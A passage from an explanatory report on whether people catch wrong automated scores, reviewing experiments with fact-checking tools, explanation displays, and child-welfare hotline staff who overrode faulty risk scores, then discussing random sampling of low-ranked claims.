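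The more wrong stance predictions people saw, the larger their errors (p = 0.014). Correct predictions seemed to reduce errors, but this result was not quite statistically significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.064). Everyone then saw the system's overall verdict and could revise their answers. The revisions roughly followed the verdict, so they reduced errors on some claims and increased them on others.

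#### Results with sliders

In the second experiment, 51 people used a version of the system with fixed predictions and 58 used one with sliders. They judged each claim true or false, stated their confidence, and won or lost up to 20 points. People with sliders averaged more points on the first three claims, where the system was less accurate. On the last two, where the system was right, the median score was about the same in both groups, but the lower-scoring participants with sliders did worse than those without.

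Across all five claims, the sliders added an estimated 1.72 points per claim (p = 0.166). The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of 4.1, so the sliders may have had no benefit. Nguyen and colleagues write in their summary that people who could interact with wrong predictions often improved their own performance, which is more than this result supports.

On the first claim, 79 per cent of the slider group moved a slider, but only about 45 per cent did so on each of the last three claims. Those who moved the sliders scored no better than those who left them alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that trying the sliders on the first claim taught people to question the system, which helped them on the second claim even if they did not move a slider.

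General suspicion could also explain the pattern, because the first three claims were all false and the last two were true. A participant who had come to doubt every "true" verdict would gain points on the first three claims and lose them on the last two, even if they couldn't tell a good prediction from a bad one. Including some true claims that the system misjudged would have helped to distinguish general suspicion from the ability to spot bad predictions.

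The participants were lay people judging whether claims were true, not professionals deciding which claims to check. They considered one claim at a time and had links to the articles. They also learned the correct answer right after each judgment, unlike most fact-checkers who adjust a ranking.

### Explanations without control

An explanation might help people notice a wrong score even if they cannot change it. Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, showed 180 Americans 12 political headlines, half of them true, with "true" or "false" labels from a simulated automated fact-checker. The participants were in six groups of 30. One group saw only the labels, and each of the others also saw a different type of explanation. Three types showed how much each word in the headline had contributed to the label, and the other two showed social media comments or extracts from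 news articles.

Participants rated how accurate each headline was, and the researchers converted the ratings into agreement scores from 1 to 4. Agreement averaged 3.24 with labels alone, and only one type of explanation, SHAP, raised it significantly, to 3.49. SHAP is a chart that shows which words pushed the prediction towards "true" and which towards "false". Another display showed the same word scores as shading in a single colour, and agreement averaged 3.21. The visual design therefore seems to have affected people's judgements.

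The explanations did not significantly affect whether people intended to share the headlines. Of 133 usable comments about the explanations, 52 per cent were positive and 27 per cent negative.

The fact-checker's labels seem to have been correct for all 12 headlines, so the study can show whether an explanation persuades people to accept a correct label, but not whether it helps them reject a wrong one. Answers varied less among people who saw SHAP or a similar chart, which Lim and Perrault interpret as a sign that these people relied on the explanations. If the labels had been wrong, this reliance could have led more people to make the same mistake.

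#### Journalists and mislabelled news

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 online workers and 27 journalists to judge eight news items with help from a simulated AI system. They had the system label one true item as fake and one fake item as true. Participants rated each item before and after seeing the system's rating. Some saw only the rating, some also saw highlighted passages and a readability grade, and others saw a short written explanation.

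| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Journalists | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The system was right about six of the eight items. Its help clearly improved the online workers' judgements, especially with a written explanation, but the journalists' small gain was not significant.

These averages conceal what happened with the two mislabelled items. Both groups became less accurate on them after seeing the system's output, even though the researchers had chosen clearly true or clearly fake items to make the mistakes easier to spot. To measure how far people followed the system, they calculated

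AI preference = (second rating − first rating) / (system's rating − first rating).

For example, a journalist might first rate an item as 80 per cent truthful, see the system's rating of 20 per cent, and change her rating to 65 per cent. Her AI preference would be 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way towards the system's rating. Journalists followed the wrong ratings much less than online workers did.

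Online workers trusted the system more and found it more useful when it explained its ratings. Journalists also found the versions with explanations more useful and reported more trust in them in the final questionnaire, but the journalists' accuracy did not improve. Ten or fewer journalists used each version, so the study could have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

People wrote the explanations in this experiment as ideal versions of what an AI system might one day produce. Language models can now write similar text, so a fluent explanation of a wrong checkworthiness score might mislead users in the same way. But a real model's explanations may be less convincing than carefully edited ones, and journalists may be more wary of a tool whose mistakes they already know. The experiment therefore cannot show how often journalists would accept a wrong score from a current language model.

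### Hotline workers who overrode wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study wrong scores in real work. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The fault made some scores wrong, mainly because the tool read zeros instead of the real entries in families' records.

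Using data on 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that the staff saw with the ones the tool should have shown. The staff still investigated about 45 per cent of reports, but chose more with high scores and fewer with low ones, which shows that they used the tool. They did not follow it blindly. The table covers reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

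| Displayed score | Reports that staff investigated | Investigated reports that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If the staff had relied only on the displayed scores, they would have investigated both groups at about the same rate. The last column suggests their choices were sound, because the social workers who visited the families found a need for services more often where the tool had underestimated the risk.

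Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool flagged reports with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave these uninvestigated. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake, so they rejected mistaken flags more often than correct ones. Some of the reports flagged by mistake may have deserved an investigation anyway, since a correct score just below the threshold still indicates a high risk.

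The same researchers later analysed the data with more robust statistical methods in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They again found that staff were less likely to follow wrong scores. They also found that staff relied slightly too much on the tool when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with it.

#### What made the overrides possible

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was essential. Staff could listen to the caller and open the original records, which the fault had not changed. They also had time to read the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may never have noticed that a score was wrong, but by reading the records they could still reach a judgement close to the one a correct score would have supported.

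The tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led staff to think they didn't need to open the records. The researchers could not test either possibility because they were studying past decisions. Their list of helpful conditions is based partly on conversations with county staff.

Experience may also affect whether people correct wrong scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline workers, found that less-experienced staff followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before they had the tool. A newsroom could have new fact-checkers choose claims from an unranked list before they start using scores. Otherwise, the newsroom could become less able to correct the software as experienced staff leave.

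People can ignore automated scores without correcting them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had randomly given some teams access to risk scores. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but discounted those in the middle, along with any that contradicted their own assessment. They argued that the tool put too much weight on past records and lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

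Such caseworkers avoid acting on many wrong scores but also gain little from correct ones. To demonstrate effective control, a study must show that people reject wrong scores more often than correct ones, as the staff in Allegheny County did. A newsroom could apply the same test to its own records. An editor would judge a sample of claims without seeing the scores, and the newsroom would then compare how often fact-checkers had rejected wrong and correct scores.

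### Claims that nobody reads

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two errors people make when relying on automated advice. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a fact-checker spends a morning on the football complaint because it has a high harm score. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when she misses the boiled-water message.

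Hotline staff could avoid errors of omission because every report reached a person, whatever its score. They investigated around 30 per cent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores. Participants in the experiments with news and claims also had to judge every item. With a ranked list, users may never read a claim with a low score, so they cannot compare the score with their own judgement.

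Suppose a list contains 500 claims, and ten of them are important enough to check today. A fact-checker reads the top 20, which include six of the ten. The other four are somewhere among the 480 claims below:

| Part of the list | Claims | Important claims | Share that are important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Unread | 480 | 4 | 0.8% |

She can reject the 14 unimportant claims at the top as soon as she reads them. But even if she judges all 20 correctly, she misses four of the ten important claims. She can calculate that 30 per cent of the claims she read were important, but not that she saw only 60 per cent of the important claims, because she doesn't know how many there were in total.

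Moving the sliders lets her see more of the list. If a new setting brings eight more claims into the top 20, she has now seen 28 of the 500. Sorting by each criterion in turn may reveal a claim that the model misjudged on only one of them. However, a claim with low scores on every criterion will stay near the bottom, and she will see no sign on the screen that it exists.

#### Random samples from lower ranks

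One remedy is to read a few claims chosen at random from the part of the list that nobody has read. If the fact-checker reads five of the 480 unread claims, the chance of finding at least one of the four important ones is

1 − (475/480 × 474/479 × 473/478 × 472/477) = 0.04, or 4 per cent.

She would have to read about 250 claims for a 95 per cent chance, so a small sample is a poor way to rescue a particular claim. Giving up five places in the top 20 for the sample would also be a mistake, because claims in the top 20 are about 36 times as likely to be important as sampled ones.

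Random samples are more useful for estimating how much the ranking misses. If she reads five random unread claims each day for 20 working days, she will have a sample of 100. Finding one important claim among them would suggest that about 1 per cent of the unread claims are important, or five a day, though an estimate based on a single discovery is imprecise.

If a random sample of *n* items contains no important ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a sample of 100, that is 3 per cent, or about 14 important claims a day among the 480, more than twice as many as she finds at the top. A sample of 600 would lower the limit to 0.5 per cent, or between two and three claims a day. A small team could spread the reading over several months, but the software or the news might change in the meantime.

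The fact-checker should judge the sampled claims before seeing their scores, as when she tests a custom criterion. The tool could also mix the sampled claims with top-ranked claims and hide which are which.

#### Targeted samples and other routes

A fact-checker who knows where the model is likely to fail can search more efficiently. Suppose 60 of the unread claims mention water or babies, and three of the four important claims are among them. Reading five of these 60 at random gives a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three, compared with 4 per cent for a random sample from all the unread claims. Other promising groups include claims just below the cut-off, claims on which two models disagree, and claims in a language the model handles badly.

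A targeted sample cannot by itself show how many important claims the whole list misses, because the fact-checker has picked the places where mistakes are most likely. She also wouldn't think of looking under "water" unless she had heard about the city's pipes. A team could divide its reading time between targeted searches, which are better for finding claims, and random samples, which can reveal unexpected kinds of mistakes.

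Fact-checkers can also check the ranking against important claims that reach them by other routes, such as tip lines or broadcast interviews. Suppose a team finds ten such claims in a month and looks up where the software ranked each one. If six were in the top 20 on the relevant day, the ranking probably places about 60 per cent of claims of this kind that high. This takes little extra reading, but ten claims is a small sample, and tip lines and broadcast interviews attract particular kinds of claim.

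Claims found by any of these routes can also help improve the scores. When people correct only the top of the list, a correction method like that of Amatya and colleagues lacks labeled examples of low-ranked claims. Labeling those claims would provide the missing examples, so the next message about boiling lead out of water might rank higher from the start.
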